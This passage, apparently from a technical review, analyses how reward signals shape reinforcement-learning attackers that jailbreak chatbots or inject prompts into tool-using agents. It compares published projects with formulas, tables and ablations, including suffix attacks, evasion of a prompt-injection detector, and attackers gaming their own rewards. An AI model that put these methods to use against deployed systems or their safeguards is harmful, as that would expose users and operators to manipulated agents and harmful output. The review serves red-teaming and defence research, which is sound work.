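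Under the rules, neither model gets an update after a round with fewer than four successful attacks. The next batch can then differ only by chance, so a stalled run would have resumed only if a later batch happened to include at least four successes.

The thresholds also allow the defender to improve while the attacker stays the same. Suppose a batch contains five successes spread over three goals. The groups for those goals contain 48 informative attacks in total, fewer than the 64 needed to update the attacker, but five successes are enough to update the defender.

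#### Success with a narrowing range of attacks

The attacker became more successful but also more repetitive. Tava measures the change in variety by comparing how much attacks on the same goal differ in meaning before and after training. A retention of 1 means the attacker is as varied as at the start, and 0.5 means it has lost half of that variety. The follow-up compared three runs that started from the same models.

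| Run | Diversity retained at iteration 12 | At iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-trained | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Co-trained, half the attacker learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 |

At iteration 12, co-training appears to protect diversity, but by iteration 24 most of the difference from the frozen-defender run has gone. Tava concludes that updating the defender delays the narrowing without preventing it. The size of the delay is uncertain because there was only one run per condition, and the two runs already differed in diversity by 0.16 after two iterations with identical settings. Still, the three co-trained runs from the first study retained between 0.70 and 0.76 at iteration 12, also well above the frozen-defender figure.

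This kind of narrowing could leave an attacker with little reward if the defender learned to block its most common approach. Late in the co-trained run, 83% to 88% of the attacks opened with the same four words. The attacker seems to have had alternatives, since attacks with other openings succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 62% for the most common one. There may be fewer alternatives than this suggests, because different openings can lead into the same basic strategy. A defender with more training might have learned to block both the common opening and the alternatives.

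### Rewarding the attacker for needless refusals

Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues' method, rewards the attacker for provoking needless refusals. This reward might keep the attacker learning after the defender has stopped giving harmful answers.

The two models compete on two criteria, whether the response is harmful and whether the defender was right to refuse or answer. If each criterion is worth 1 point, the attacker's reward is as follows, ignoring smaller terms for formatting and for staying faithful to the original request.

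| Attacker's prompt | Defender's response | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful answer | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer that is not a refusal | 0 |
| Harmful | Refusal | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | −2 |

Even against a defender that never gives a harmful answer, the attacker can therefore earn either 0 or −2, and it can learn from the difference. But what it learns may not help it find jailbreaks. It learns to make harmless requests look suspicious. With harmful requests, it learns to get safe answers instead of refusals, which may or may not bring it closer to getting a harmful answer.

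This signal can also disappear, because a defender that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one leaves the attacker with −2 each time. The trained defenders came fairly close to this on harmless requests. On WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 99.2% before training and 96.9% after. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the figure fell from 98.4% to 93.6%. Refusals became several times more common but stayed rare on this benchmark, although the attacker's own prompts may well have provoked more of them.

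In the co-training runs, the attacker's success declined as the defender improved. An attacker trained against a fixed defender kept a high success rate. But only about 60% of its rewritten prompts stayed faithful to the original request, whether harmful or harmless, so part of its success came from changing the task.

The co-trained attacker also kept a wider range of tactics. No single tactic accounted for more than 30% of its attacks, whereas the attacker trained alone used one tactic in 86.3% of them. This benefit of co-training is more lasting than the one Tava found. A varied attacker is also harder to block with a single patch.

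It is unclear how much the refusal reward contributed to these results. The paper's main comparisons change which roles train and whether the models reason in private before they write, but they do not remove the refusal reward on its own. The algorithm also differs in that it compares each attack with the attacker's whole batch, not only with other attempts at the same goal, so a goal on which every attempt fails can still affect the update.

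### Why some runs stall

The clearest recorded stalls in attacker training happened outside co-training. Yin and colleagues' attackers made no progress against GPT-5.6-Terra and, under standard GRPO, little progress against Meta-SecAlign-8B. Both defenders were frozen and already robust when training began. Most of the co-training projects started with small defenders that had ordinary safety training, so the attacker had some successes to learn from.

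An attacker can learn even when those early successes are rare, if the batches are large enough. Tava's untrained attackers succeeded on at most 4% of the development goals at the first attempt, but they still learned because 1,536 attacks per batch produced enough informative groups. With only a few dozen attacks per batch, an attacker with the same success rate would often have had no informative groups.

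The balance of training between the two models probably matters too. AdvGRPO gives each side ten steps at a time, and its attacker lost ground to the defender despite a head start. Tava's attacker had no head start but took about ten times as many steps as the defender, and it gained ground on the defender. This comparison is only suggestive because the two projects also used different models, rewards and defender training methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried switching sides after every step instead of every ten, but this kept the balance equal and barely changed the average ASR on WildJailbreak (22.9%, compared with 21.8%).

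Once the defender patches a weakness, the attacker needs another approach that still works at least occasionally. GPT-Red's attacker could test and revise attacks before submitting one, and it kept finding new strategies. AdvGRPO's attacker relied on a narrow set of fictional scenarios, and its progress levelled off while the defender remained vulnerable to other jailbreaks.

No project has varied all of these conditions separately. Researchers have more reason to publish a run that worked than one that stalled, so complete stalls may be more common than these five projects suggest.

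## Partial credit for failed attacks

An attacker learns nothing from a group of attacks that all earn zero, even if some came closer to working. One attack may get a one-line refusal, while another gets a vague answer with one useful detail. Partial credit gives each attack a graded score, so the second earns more than the first and the attacker can learn from the difference.

The same applies to a defense with several layers. A filter may block one attack before the model sees it, while another gets past the filter and the model refuses it. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* that giving both failures the same score hides the attacker's progress in getting past the filter.

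The score can come from the defender's answer, its output probabilities, or the text of the attack. The designs below score each attempt on its own, whereas some other projects compare it with the best attempt so far.

### Scoring the defender's answer

In AdvGRPO, GPT-4.1 acts as the judge and rates each answer from 0 to 10 on three scales. The first, a, is how well the answer matches the intent of the harmful request. The others are how harmful its content is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The attack score is

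A = a(c + d) / 200

The table applies the formula to four made-up sets of ratings.

| Answer | a | c | d | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague answer with a little harmful content | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.12 |
| Detailed but harmless answer on the topic | 6 | 0 | 9 | 0.27 |
| Detailed harmful answer | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0.77 |

A binary judge might give the first three answers zero. The formula gives them different scores, but it ranks the harmless answer above the slightly harmful one because detail can make up for a lack of harm. With full marks for intent and detail, an entirely harmless answer would earn 0.5. A good judge should rarely give a harmless answer full marks for intent, but the attacker can still gain by getting the defender to write long, safe answers.

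If the rating for intent, a, is 0, the score is 0 however harmful or detailed the answer is. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose this design so that the attacker could not earn a reward by steering the defender to an unrelated subject. But a flat refusal also gets a = 0, so if all eight attacks on a goal draw flat refusals, all eight scores are 0 and the reward is as sparse as a binary one. This kind of partial credit therefore helps only when the defender sometimes gives part of an answer.

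When every attack fails, a graded reward can also mislead the attacker by turning a meaningless difference between very low scores into a strong training signal. Suppose the judge gives seven refusals a score of 0 but rates the eighth 1 for intent and 1 for detail, perhaps because it is worded more politely, for a score of 0.005. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is tiny here, so this attack gets an advantage of about 2.6, the same as a lone complete success among seven failures.

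In longer conversations, Bullwinkel and colleagues give each of the defender's answers its own value of A. The attacker sends up to three messages during training, and the conversation ends early if A exceeds 0.9. Because each message's reward depends on the immediate answer, a message that gets a partial answer can earn credit even if the defender refuses the next message, but one that only sets up a later success earns little.

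### Using the defender's probabilities

A model that refuses still assigns some probability to complying. If the attacker's developer can read the defender's word probabilities, they can choose a target answer and measure how likely the defender was to give it. Unlike a rubric with a gate, this measure can separate two attacks that draw identical refusals. For example, the defender might give each word of the target a probability of 1% under one attack and 2% under the other. Researchers often express this as perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model and would be 100 for the first attack and 50 for the second.

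This form of partial credit requires more access than many attackers have, since some services return only the finished text. It also rewards progress towards one particular wording, which may not bring the attack closer to success.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *The Attacker Moves Second* while testing StruQ, a defense that trains a model to ignore instructions placed in its data. Their attacker had to make the defended model output a target phrase, and its reward depended only on the perplexity of that phrase. In the run they describe, the attacker could write both the phrase and the text around it, and it soon learned to raise its reward by repeating a string many times. Language models in general tend to continue a repeated pattern, so the higher reward gave no meaningful evidence about the defense.

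StruQ did have a real weakness, since Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement learning attack eventually diverted the model from its task in every case they tested. But the repetition shows why a rising score alone doesn't prove such a weakness. Nasr and colleagues recommend using scoring functions that stay close to real success and carefully reading what the attacker writes. They also checked all their successful attacks by hand.

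Their attack on another defense, Data Sentinel, used partial credit for a task with two parts. Data Sentinel tests each input by asking a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input. If the model fails to repeat the key, the defense flags the input. The attacker therefore had to redirect the main model without disturbing the separate one, and its score combined the perplexity of the target answer with the perplexity of the key. The early attacks all scored poorly. Midway through training, the attacker found a handful that partly got past the defense, then refined them quickly. The graded score helped the attacker improve once its attempts began to differ, although progress was still slow at the start.

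To attack agents that use tools, Nasr and colleagues used a search method in which a language model rewrites earlier attacks. They explain that a binary score would make this search close to random, because the program could not tell which failures were worth improving. They did not find the log-probability useful either, which fits Chen and colleagues' view that such probabilities are a weak guide for prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues instead gave the rewriting model the defender's outputs and a score from 1 to 10 from a separate critic model. They did not compare this version with a binary one, and they warn that critics and other automated judges can also be manipulated.

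### Scoring the attack itself

If the defender's answers carry no information, a judge can still grade the attacker's writing. AdvGRPO's prompt score is f(s + h)/200, where f, s and h are ratings from 0 to 10 for faithfulness to the goal, adherence to the assigned attack strategy, and coherence. Because faithfulness multiplies the other two ratings, a fluent prompt about something else scores zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues also set the score to zero when code blocks, numbered lists or similar formatting suggest that the attacker has answered the harmful request instead of writing an attack, which was a common failure in training on longer conversations.

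The attacker now has two scores, and if they are added directly, the prompt score can outweigh the more important attack score. Against a robust defender, attack scores may differ by only a few hundredths, while prompt scores differ by several tenths. AdvGRPO therefore uses a method called GDPO, which normalises each score separately within the group before adding them. The next table uses invented scores for four attacks on one goal, with AdvGRPO's weights of 1 for the attack score and 0.5 for the prompt score.

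| Attack | Attack score | Prompt score | Result if added, then normalised | Result if normalised, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.94 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | −1.41 | −1.08 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.94 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.3 | −0.47 | 1.23 |

Only attack 4 drew anything from the defender. If the program adds the scores before normalising them, attack 4 gets a negative advantage because its prompt is poorly written, and the update makes it less likely. If it normalises the scores before adding them, attack 4 gets the highest result. A final normalisation across the whole batch changes the scale of these results but not their order.

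Separate normalisation cannot help when the attack scores are all equal. Prompt quality then determines the whole update, even though its weight is only one half, so the attacker only learns to write tidier prompts.

The problem starts before the attack scores disappear completely. Suppose that prompt scores vary in every group, attack scores vary in only some groups, and the two are unrelated. If the attack score has a weight of 1 and the prompt score a weight of 0.5, prompt scores account for most of the variation in the combined score once attack scores vary in fewer than a quarter of the groups.

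These dangers follow from the equations, but Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report a run in which they occurred. The researchers include the prompt score to give the attacker feedback on its writing early in training, when attack rewards are sparse. That feedback is less useful to an attacker that already writes well but has not found a weakness.

Their ablation gives weak support for normalising the scores separately. Without separate normalisation, the finished defender's average ASR rose from 4.9% to 5.9% on HarmBench and from 22.9% to 27.3% on DAN. Both changes are small compared with the spread across three runs. On HarmBench, the standard deviation also rose from 1.2 to 5.0 points, which might mean training became less reliable.

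### Sharing the credit among words

Even a graded score is usually a single number for the whole attack. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *Automatic LLM Red Teaming*, divide the credit among its tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model produces one at a time. One part of their attacker chooses a guide, such as a persona to adopt, and another writes the message. A safety classifier, Llama Guard, estimates how harmful the defender's answer and the attacker's message are. The score for the whole message is

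harm of the answer − harm of the message + similarity between the message and its guide

To find a token's share, the program masks the token and recalculates the score. The token's reward is the original score minus the new one. If the score is 0.70 with the token and 0.65 without it, the token's reward is 0.05.

Masking one token at a time misses some interactions between tokens. In the paper's example, "Mutiny the pirate and steal his ship", the hostile meaning disappears only if both "Mutiny" and "steal" are masked. Belaire and colleagues therefore mask both single tokens and pairs, and average the results. To limit computation, they do this only for the tokens that receive the most attention inside the classifier.

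The defender never receives the masked message. In the equations, its answer stays the same while the classifier rescores the exchange. The reward therefore measures how much a token affects the classifier's score, which may differ from how much it influenced the defender. If the answer is a flat refusal, its harm score will probably stay near zero whichever token the program masks. The remaining credit then goes to tokens that make the message look harmless or keep it close to its guide, much as AdvGRPO's prompt score rewards tidy writing.

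Belaire and colleagues compared this method with spreading the reward evenly, giving more of it to later tokens, and masking only single tokens. Their full method produced the best training curve. All four versions start from a graded score, so the comparison shows the value of dividing up the credit but not of using a graded score.

### Graded against binary rewards

*A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of graded and binary rewards. Its attacker is a small neural network that chooses how to edit a prompt template, for example by shortening or rephrasing it, and a helper language model makes the edit. An encoder turns the defender's answer and a reference answer from an unaligned model into lists of numbers, and their similarity gives the graded reward. The binary reward is 1 if the similarity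 exceeds 0.7 and the defender's answer contains no refusal phrases, and 0 otherwise.

The table shows the ASR with 95% confidence intervals across five runs. The second column gives the average for harmful requests that the attacker had not modified.

| Defender | Unmodified requests | Binary reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% | 32.4% (26.5–38.2) | 36.8% (35.2–38.4) |
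| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 31.4% (28.8–34.0) | 35.2% (33.8–36.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 63.1% (57.2–69.0) | 46.4% (44.6–48.2) |
| Tiny-aya | 38.8% | 59.2% (54.5–64.0) | 49.4% (47.4–51.3) |

The graded reward did slightly better than the binary reward on the two Llama models, although the intervals overlap. It did clearly worse on Qwen and Tiny-aya. Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that when defenders refuse more often, a binary reward gives the attacker too few successes to learn from. On easier defenders, successes are common enough, and a graded reward can pull the attacker towards answers that resemble the reference but aren't successes.

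A further test, with safety classifiers placed before and after each defender, fits the first half of this explanation. The classifiers replaced anything they flagged with a fixed refusal, which made successful attacks rarer. The graded reward then did better than the binary reward in every pairing of defender and classifier, including those with Qwen and Tiny-aya. Cost limited these runs to 10,000 steps, so it is unclear whether the binary reward would have caught up with more training.

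The second half is less certain. Qwen rejected unmodified requests about as often as the smaller Llama model, so its weakness only became apparent once the attacker started editing prompts. The attacker with the graded reward also had a lower average similarity on Qwen than the one with the binary reward (0.57 compared with 0.65), whereas an attacker that pursued similarity at the expense of success should have had a higher one. One possible reason is that the paper describes the graded reward inconsistently, as the average similarity across questions in the main text but as the highest similarity among them, divided by the number of steps, in the appendix. The measure of success also favours the binary reward, because the two apply almost exactly the same test.

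One published example shows that similarity is only loosely related to harm. The request was about teaching children to use firearms. A flat refusal scored 0.35, a later failed attempt scored 0.78, and the attempt that counted as a success scored 0.93, so the attacker had gained most of the available reward before it succeeded. Even the success was doubtful, because much of the answer was safety advice, such as checking the law, storing guns securely and finding a qualified instructor.

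Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, tested partial credit in a setting where success is easier to verify. Their attacker, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, talks to a 32-billion-parameter agent that has access to tools such as email and banking. It succeeds if the agent carries out a forbidden action, which the program can check directly. The reward is

(success + coherence) × penalties

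An attack scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. A judge also rates the coherence of the attacker's strategy from 0 to 1, whatever the outcome. The total is multiplied by 0.5 if the agent refuses, by 0.4 if it ends the conversation, and by a smaller factor if the attack is gibberish.

For a coherence score of 0.8, a successful attack with no penalties earns 1.8. A failure without a refusal earns 0.8, a failure with a refusal earns 0.4, and a failure where the agent refuses and ends the conversation earns 0.16.

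Nellessen and Kachman then trained a version without the coherence score and tested both versions on 41 difficult tasks kept out of training.

| Measure | With coherence score | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Chance of success within ten attempts | 80.4% | 63.6% |
| Refusal rate | 10.0% | 14.9% |
| Average attempts to first success on solved tasks | 1.3 | 4.8 |

Partial credit does better on all four measures, but the ablation removes more than the coherence score. Without that score, every failure earns 0, and multiplying 0 by the refusal penalty still gives 0. The attacker therefore stops learning that a failure without a refusal is better than one with a refusal. This information about the agent's behaviour may have helped more than the coherence score.

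The version with partial credit also trained on conversations of up to three attacker messages, while the version without it trained on single messages. In a separate comparison, attackers trained on these longer conversations peaked at 77.4% during training, and those trained on single messages peaked at 73.1%, so conversation length might explain part of the 8.5-point gap.

Both versions started with some successes, because Nellessen and Kachman chose training tasks on which the untrained attacker succeeded 6% to 20% of the time. Even at 6%, about 63% of their groups of 16 attacks would be informative under a binary reward. They call their method a "cold start" only because the attacker saw no example attacks before training. Their experiment suggests that partial credit can improve an existing signal, but it does not test whether partial credit can help an attacker with no successes.

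### When extra rewards change the goal

A reward for partial progress can favor repeated failure over success. In the firearms example, five failed attempts at a similarity of 0.78 would average 0.78 per step, while four flat refusals followed by the success would average 0.47. An attacker trained on the total reward would therefore get more reward by repeating the near miss.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add rewards without this side effect. They recall a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for moving towards its destination but was not penalised for moving away, so it learned to ride in small circles and collect the reward on every lap.

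Their solution is to assign each state s a potential, Φ(s), which estimates how promising it is. Moving from state s to state s′ earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards slightly less weight than earlier ones. Progress now earns a reward, and losing that progress costs the same amount, apart from discounting. If γ is 1 and the potential goes from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.5 and finally to 0 at the end of the episode, the extra rewards are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.5. They add up to zero.

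In general, each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. If the potential at the end of every episode is 0, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The attacker cannot change this total, so the behaviour that was best under the original reward is still the best. The extra rewards can only affect how quickly the attacker finds that behaviour.

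For single-message attacks, this condition rules out partial credit. The starting state is the attack goal, and the episode ends after the attacker's only action, writing the message. Every attack on that goal therefore gets the same extra reward, −Φ(s₀), whether it nearly worked or failed badly. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes this constant and leaves the advantages unchanged. Treating each token as a separate action does not help if the algorithm scores the whole message by its total reward, because the extra rewards still add up to the same constant.

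Any single-message reward that gives different failures different scores therefore breaks the condition. This includes AdvGRPO's rubric and prompt score, the perplexity rewards, and Nellessen and Kachman's coherence score. Suppose one of Nellessen and Kachman's attacks always fails but never draws a refusal, while another succeeds a quarter of the time and draws a refusal the rest of the time. If both score 0.8 for coherence, the attacker gets an average reward of 0.8 for the attack that never works and 0.75 for the one that sometimes does.

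Longer conversations offer more opportunities to use potential-based rewards, because a program could raise the potential when the defender reveals part of an answer and lower it when the defender moves back toward refusing. None of the projects above does this. Mohammedalamen and colleagues reward similarity at every step, and Bullwinkel and colleagues score each answer without subtracting the previous answer's score. Belaire and colleagues do use subtraction in their token rewards, but to compare a message with a masked copy of itself rather than one state with the next.

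Mohammedalamen and colleagues tried a reward equal to the similarity minus 1, so that every reward was zero or negative. In episodes of fixed length, this does not change which behaviour earns the most, but the attacker learned less well, especially against Qwen.

Training can succeed even when the condition is broken, as Nellessen and Kachman's attacker shows. It had enough real successes for the larger reward to matter, and its success rate on the difficult tasks rose from 1.7% to 67.0%. The risk is greater when there are almost no successes, because partial credit then makes up nearly all of the reward. A developer can detect the problem by recording verified successes separately from the training reward. If the reward rises while verified successes stay at zero, the attacker may be getting closer to a weakness or only getting better at earning partial credit. Someone has to read the attacks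 to tell which is happening.

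## Bonuses for near successes and extra weight on rare successes

A rubric scores each attack on its own, so two attacks that get the same flat refusal can easily earn the same reward. Comparing them directly on which looks more likely to work can still separate them. Other projects give failures zero reward and put more weight on the few successes in each update. This only helps an attacker that already succeeds occasionally.

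### Comparing each attack with the best one so far

Chen and colleagues built a system called AutoInject to attack agents that use tools. For each combination of a user's task and an injection goal, it trains a new attacker with 1.5 billion parameters. The attacker writes a suffix of at most 30 tokens, which the program adds to the end of a fixed injection. Training goes like this:

1. The attacker writes eight suffixes.
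2. The program tries each suffix on the defender. It records whether the agent carried out the injected instruction and whether it finished the user's task.
3. A separate feedback model, usually GPT-4o-mini, compares each new suffix with the best one so far. It reasons about which is more likely to work, then answers 1 if the new suffix is better and 0 if it is not. The program uses the probability of a 1 as the comparison score.
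4. The program calculates the reward as 0.7 for a successful injection, plus 0.3 if the agent finished the user's task, plus the comparison score multiplied by a weight w.
5. If the reward is the highest so far, the suffix becomes the new reference for later comparisons.
6. GRPO updates the attacker. The loop ends when a suffix succeeds without disrupting the user's task, or when the attacker has used 260 queries.

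Because the comparison score is a probability, eight failures usually get eight different rewards. The attacker can therefore start learning before its first success.

The weight w is 0.8 for the first tenth of the query budget, 0.5 until 30% of the budget is used, 0.3 until half is used, and 0.1 after that. Chen and colleagues lower it so that real outcomes matter more as training goes on. The table shows why this is useful, with made-up scores for two suffixes. Suffix A fails, the agent finishes the user's task, and the comparison score is 0.9. Suffix B succeeds but disrupts the user's task, and its comparison score is 0.2.

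| Weight w | Reward for A (failure) | Reward for B (success) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.72 |

At the highest weight, the failure earns more than the success. Lowering the weight corrects this, but has no effect on a group in which every attack fails and the agent always finishes the user's task. Only the comparison scores vary in such a group, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so weights of 0.1 and 0.8 produce the same advantages.

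### Does the comparison help?

AgentDojo is a benchmark for prompt injection against agents. On its 949 cases, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the defender, AutoInject succeeded on 58.0% and the best of six hand-written templates on 23.6%. With GPT-5-nano as the defender, the figures were 11.5% and 1.6%. On 32 difficult cases with Meta-SecAlign-70B, AutoInject succeeded on seven and the best template on one. AutoInject gets up to 260 attempts per case, so its success rates are not comparable with ASR@1.

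Both the reward and the attacker's training contributed to these results. Chen and colleagues tested a simple search that used the same reward but changed parts of the best suffix at random. It reached 4.8% on GPT-5-nano, less than half of AutoInject's rate.

They also removed the feedback model and the weight updates, separately and together, on AgentDojo's 144 banking cases.

| Version | ASR with GPT-4.1-nano | ASR with GPT-5-nano |
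|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| No feedback model | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| No weight updates | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Neither | 90.5% | 17.4% |

The feedback model made little difference with GPT-4.1-nano, where successes were common. With GPT-5-nano, it added 11.6 percentage points when the attacker's weights were updating, but only 2 points when they were frozen. It therefore seems to help mainly by giving the attacker something to learn from, rather than by helping the program keep the best suffix. The 11.6-point gain is about twice its standard error, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

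This ablation is more informative about cold starts than most. AutoInject stops working on a case once it fully succeeds, so nearly all of its learning on each case happens while the attacker is still failing. However, the version with neither component still broke 17.4% of the cases, so it may have been close to succeeding on many of the others.

### When the feedback model is wrong

The feedback model receives the two suffixes and the two tasks but not the defender's response, so it has to predict from the text alone which suffix is closer to working. It is also instructed to favour suffixes that look more sophisticated and are less likely to trigger a safety filter. Neither quality guarantees progress against a particular defender.

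The suffixes also make the prediction harder, because many are strings of unrelated words and symbols. One family of nonsensical suffixes, built around a repeated liturgical word, broke up to 70 of the 949 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chen and colleagues suspect that the word came from examples in the attacker's instructions. A reader who knew nothing about the defender would have little reason to expect that word to work.

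Random mistakes by the feedback model slow the attacker, but they partly cancel out over many comparisons. A consistent bias is worse. If the feedback model always ranks elaborate suffixes higher, the attacker learns to write them whether or not they affect the defender. In a group with no successes, nothing else in the reward corrects this.

Mistakes can also last, because a suffix that wrongly wins a comparison may become the reference for later comparisons. The attacker's instructions can include this reference, which encourages the attacker to write variations on the same mistake.

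The published algorithm does not recalculate the record when the weight drops, so a bad reference is hard to replace. Suppose suffix A from the table sets the record at 1.02 early in training. Once w is 0.3 or lower, a suffix that succeeds but disrupts the user's task can earn at most 1.0, so suffix A, which failed, stays as the reference. The attacker still learns from the success because it earns more than the failures in its group, but later comparisons still use suffix A.

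Before training, a developer could test a feedback model on pairs of past attacks in which one succeeded and the other failed. If the model often ranks the failed attack higher, it is unlikely to rank two failures any more accurately.

### Rewarding improvement and milestones

*TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) rewards progress with a fixed formula. Its system learns which of 164 jailbreak strategies to choose by raising its preference for those that earn high rewards, and it does not train a language model. It gets ten attempts at each goal. An evaluator scores each attempt from 0 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as a success.

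If s is the new score and s* is the best earlier score on the same goal, the main parts of the reward are:

- **Base reward:** 2 points for each point of score up to 4, then 6 for each point up to 7 and 10 for each point above that.
- **Proximity bonus:** 8 × ((s − 4)/3)² for scores from 4 up to, but not including, 7.
- **Improvement bonus:** 1.8 × (s − s*) if the score has improved, plus another 0.8 × (s − s*) if s is at least 5.
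- **Milestone bonus:** 3 points for each whole number from 1 to 5 that the best score reaches for the first time, and 4.5 points for each one from 6 to 9.

An answer that is not a refusal also earns s/10. The next table adds these parts for four cases. It leaves out smaller terms for variety and staying on topic, and a bonus for succeeding within three attempts.

| Best earlier score | New score | Reward |
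|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 36.9 |
| 6 | 6 | 24.2 |
| 6 | 7 (success) | 33.8 |
| 4 | 7 (success) | 46.5 |

A second attempt that scores 6 earns much less than the first. This lessens a weakness of rewarding similarity at every step, where a system can keep earning reward by repeating a near miss. The total from the milestone bonus and the main improvement bonus depends only on the final best score. A system with a final best score of 6 receives 30.3 points from them, whether it gets there in one jump or in six steps.

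For the same earlier best score, a success usually earns more than a near miss, but not always, because the proximity bonus disappears at 7. If the earlier best is 4, a failed attempt that scores 6.9 earns about 48.6, slightly more than a success that scores 7. A jump from 4 to 6 also earns more than turning a 6 into a success. In both cases, the success would earn more if it came early enough for the speed bonus. The system carries its preferences over from one goal to the next, so it could come to favour strategies that make quick early progress over those that end in success.

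These bonuses also depend on an accurate evaluator. If the evaluator wrongly gives a failed attack a score of 6, the system collects bonuses for progress it hasn't made. It then gets no improvement or milestone bonus on that goal for real progress up to a score of 6. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh compared their evaluator with majority votes by three human annotators. Its balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 0.74, compared with about 0.92 for two other automated judges.

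Of the five methods tested, the system had the highest success rate on six of seven defenders, ranging from 45.6% to 97.9%. The bonuses' contribution is unclear because the ablations removed the strategy tree and the library of past attacks but kept the reward the same. On the seventh defender, GPT-OSS-120B, all five methods failed on all 520 goals. If a defender always refuses, the score may never reach 4, where the proximity bonus begins.

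### Choosing between two failures

AdvGame, built by Paulus and colleagues, updates the attacker towards whichever of two attempts its judge prefers. This could in principle keep the attacker learning after it stops succeeding, because a judge that must pick the better attempt can do so even when both fail.

The judge's choice between two failed attacks is useful only if one came closer to succeeding. If one attack draws a plain refusal and the other draws a refusal with one revealing detail, the judge has a good reason to prefer the second. If both draw the same refusal, the choice can only depend on something else, such as the wording of the attacks or the order in which the judge reads them. The update then trains the attacker on an arbitrary choice as if it were a real preference. Allowing ties would avoid this, but the attacker would again learn nothing from the pair.

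A choice between two attempts also doesn't show how much better the chosen one is, unless the judge gives a confidence level, as AutoInject's feedback model does.

### Estimating how likely a rare answer is

A reward can also measure how close the defender came to giving a harmful answer, even if it refused. In 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, introduced one such reward, the propensity bound (PRBO). It is a lower bound on how often, and how fully, a model's responses meet a given criterion, according to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page.

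As Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, the original defender gives harmful answers too rarely to sample, so the program samples answers from a modified version that gives them more readily. It then corrects for how much less likely the original defender was to give the same answers.

Let p(y) be the probability that the original defender gives answer y to an attack, and q(y) the probability that the modified version does. S(y) is the judge's score for the answer, from 0 to 1. A standard bound of this kind is

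log(average of S under p) ≥ average under q of [log S(y) + log p(y) − log q(y)]

The average of S under p equals the average of S(y)p(y)/q(y) under q, because multiplying and dividing by q(y) leaves each term unchanged. The inequality follows because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

Suppose two attacks both draw refusals from the original defender, while the modified version always gives fully harmful answers. The original defender is a thousand times less likely than the modified one to give each of those answers under the first attack, and a hundred times less likely under the second. The bounds are log 0.001 and log 0.01, or about −6.9 and −4.6, so the second attack gets a higher reward. If the estimates are accurate, the original defender would give a harmful answer to the first attack at least 0.1% of the time and to the second at least 1%.

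This method is more flexible than rewarding the probability of one target phrase, because any answer that the judge scores highly can count. But the bound can be far too low if the original defender would comply in very different words from the modified version. The method also requires the original defender's word probabilities and a modified version to sample from, so it is mainly an option for developers and for researchers who study open models.

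Burzyński and colleagues tested PRBO in two ways, using a 9-billion-parameter attacker. In one test, they trained a separate attacker for each prohibited behaviour, choosing behaviours on which thousands of attempts by an attacker without reinforcement learning had all failed. PRBO never succeeded in 11 of the 12 combinations of behaviour and defender. In the remaining combination, its average success rate was 10%, and at least one of the three training runs had no successes.

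Part of the problem was that the attacker often refused to write attacks, even at the end of training. Burzyński and colleagues repeated one of the failed experiments with an attacker they had first trained not to refuse, but only one of three runs had any successes. Increasing the group size from 64 to 256 did not help in any of three runs.

In the other test, one attacker was trained on eight behaviours at once and evaluated on 39 others. With Gemma 4 as the defender, PRBO's average success rate on the new behaviours was 60.0%, compared with 7.0% for training directly on the judge's score. With GPT-OSS-120B as the defender, the rates were 62.8% and 56.4%.

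Training on several behaviours may let the attacker learn from easier ones before it progresses to harder ones. The attackers in this test also overcame their initial refusals. The results suggest that a reward that varies between failures can help a great deal, but may not be enough when the attacker has only one very difficult goal. Burzyński and colleagues used a different kind of modified defender from the one in Transluce's earlier jailbreak work, so a better choice of defender might have improved the results on single behaviours.

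### Giving rare successes more weight

*PISmith*, the prompt injection method by Yin and colleagues, keeps a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It changes how the attacker explores and how strongly it learns from each success. Both changes are strongest when the average reward is near zero and fade as that average approaches a threshold τ, which Yin and colleagues set at 0.5.

The first change is an entropy bonus, which counters the entropy spiral by encouraging varied attacks. For an average reward r̄ below τ, the strength of the bonus is

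β = 0.001 + 0.009 × (τ − r̄)/τ

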